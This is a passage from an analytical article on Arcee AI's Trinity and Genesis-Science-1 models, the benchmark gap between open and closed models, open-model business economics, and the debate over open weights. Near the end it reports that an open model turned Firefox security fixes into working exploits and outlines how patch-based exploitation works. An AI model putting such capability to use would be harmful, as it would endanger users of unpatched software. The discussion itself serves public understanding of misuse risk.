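Ergo wins all three of Amazon's private tests, whose tasks the company kept out of training, though it may have an advantage there because Amazon knows what its own work looks like. Kimi beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, which is public, but trails it by 58.6 to 85.3 on Amazon's private software tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Most published estimates, including Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026,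 may therefore somewhat understate the lag.

Amazon's table omits both Trinity and Laguna S 2.1, a model from the startup Poolside with similar attention layers. Nvidia released the 561-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in late spring, after Trinity, and it now scores close to zero on tests that the leaders mostly pass, which suggests how quickly the field has moved. Artificial Analysis gave Trinity 11 on its main index in the autumn, while Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports 55 for Kimi at its October launch. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, but that probably wouldn't explain such a large gap.

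Arcee no longer says it is competing for first place. Mark McQuade told Fortune that the US had "kind of dropped the ball on open source" and that Arcee wanted to catch up with the Chinese models. Dina reports that Arcee is chasing GLM Flash, Z.ai's cheaper line. This is a sensible target for a company of Arcee's size. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, more than seven times as many as Trinity. GLM Flash is also an awkward target, because Arcee sells GLM-5.3 Flash through its own service, and any customer who wants that model on American servers can already have it.

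### Genesis-Science-1

Arcee is developing its next large model in partnership with the US Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories. It announced the model, Genesis-Science-1, on 22 July 2026 as a "trillion-parameter-class" language model for scientific research, built on the next generation of Trinity. Arcee promised to publish the weights, a technical report and demonstrations later in the year.

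Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes work that is much messier than a benchmark question. A scientist might inherit an old Fortran program, a half-finished simulation and logs that contradict each other, and have to decide which result to trust and what to run next. The company says it will turn situations like this into training environments, including the partial results and failures. The model will work in a sandbox that records every tool call and code change, so another researcher can check how it reached a conclusion. Anything that involves safety, publication or the use of resources will need human approval.

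The laboratories will supply data, define the tasks and judge the results. Arcee will do the training and find the computing power. Neither side's announcement mentions any payment to Arcee, so the partnership may bring prestige and rare training data but little revenue.

On 7 August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) made Genesis-Science-1 the first model in the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a wider programme that invites other organisations to contribute data and models. Arcee is the only industry partner named on the department's portal for the programme. The department also has another supplier of open models, Reflection. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that the company would provide models to the national laboratories, half a year before it had released one.

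By early December, Arcee does not seem to have released Genesis-Science-1, which leaves it less than four weeks to keep its promise. The schedule was always tight. The department asked for the first pretraining data by 28 August and the first post-training data by 14 September. If the model has a trillion parameters, activates the same share of them as Trinity, and trains on the same 17 trillion tokens of text, pretraining would take about two and a half times as much computation as Trinity's, or roughly 80 days on a cluster of the same size. A run that began in early September would have ended in late November, with a month left for post-training. Arcee may have started earlier or rented more processors, but if it has to rush post-training, the model may suffer as the Preview did.

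At $5 per processor-hour, that run would cost about $20 million, as much as Arcee's entire 2025 programme. The September funding covers this comfortably, but it would not cover many failures followed by another model of the same size every few months, which is the pace of the leading laboratories.

### Whether small companies can keep up

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told VentureBeat in April that startups may be the ones to count on for American open-source AI, and that Arcee showed it was possible. Trinity is decent evidence for this. Thirty people with $20 million trained a base model that roughly matched a similarly sized Chinese model from six months earlier. Techniques also spread quickly through published papers, so a newcomer can start from what others learned at great expense.

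Training one good model doesn't guarantee a lasting place in the market. Interconnects calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated", and according to the summer report, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. Users can switch to a better open model in an afternoon and have little reason to stay with the second-best. Money doesn't guarantee a lasting place either. Reflection raised about a hundred times what Arcee spent on Trinity, but its model Beam ranked near the bottom of Amazon's table within weeks of its release.

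Arcee's strongest American competitors can also afford to give models away because they earn their money elsewhere. Amazon rents out the servers that run them. Lambert argues that Nvidia wants many companies to use AI because a few giant customers could design their own chips and cut its profits. He considers the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November a major setback for American open models. If he is right, the supply of these models depends heavily on the strategy of a few large companies. That is a reason to want independent developers, though it also casts doubt on whether they can compete on price.

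Giving away the weights makes business sense for some smaller companies. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could serve the customers it couldn't, so the model could still spread. Arcee, by contrast, had spare capacity and too few paying customers.

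The best prospect for a company like Arcee is probably specialised work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take over more repetitive automation, where a cheap model that does one job reliably is worth more than a brilliant one, and that this success will fund more such models. It argues that the long-term outcome depends more on revenue than on ability. Specialised work fits Arcee's long-standing skill in customising models, the choice of GLM Flash as a target and the work with the national laboratories. It doesn't obviously require a new trillion-parameter model, since a company could customise Ergo or Gemma instead.

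### Whether stronger open weights are desirable

Supporters of open weights want people to be able to use AI without needing permission from a few companies. With open weights, a laboratory can keep the exact model it used for a published result, and a hospital can run a model without sending its records elsewhere. Competition also lowers prices. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face, says open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones for some uses.

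Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to Krywko. OpenAI sells closed models, but the economic worry is serious. If any hosting company can sell a model without paying to train it, developers may struggle to fund the next one. Arcee's own revenue is some evidence that the problem is real.

Misuse is the more urgent objection. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish a fix in the program's code before the update reaches users. An attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw and exploit it until the update arrives, and a user only has to click a link to fall victim. Turning a fix into an attack used to take a skilled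 person.

A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch for people using it to write attacks and block their accounts, which isn't possible with open weights. Defenders can use the same open model to find flaws and ship updates faster, and people can write attacks with closed models too. But defenders have to update millions of machines, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't been updated yet.

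Trinity's release probably added little to this danger, since attackers could already download stronger models. But an American open model that overtook the Chinese ones, as Arcee set out to build, would be the best tool available to everyone, including attackers, and a ban on Chinese weights would not cover it. Testing for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights would therefore matter much more for such a model than it did for Trinity.
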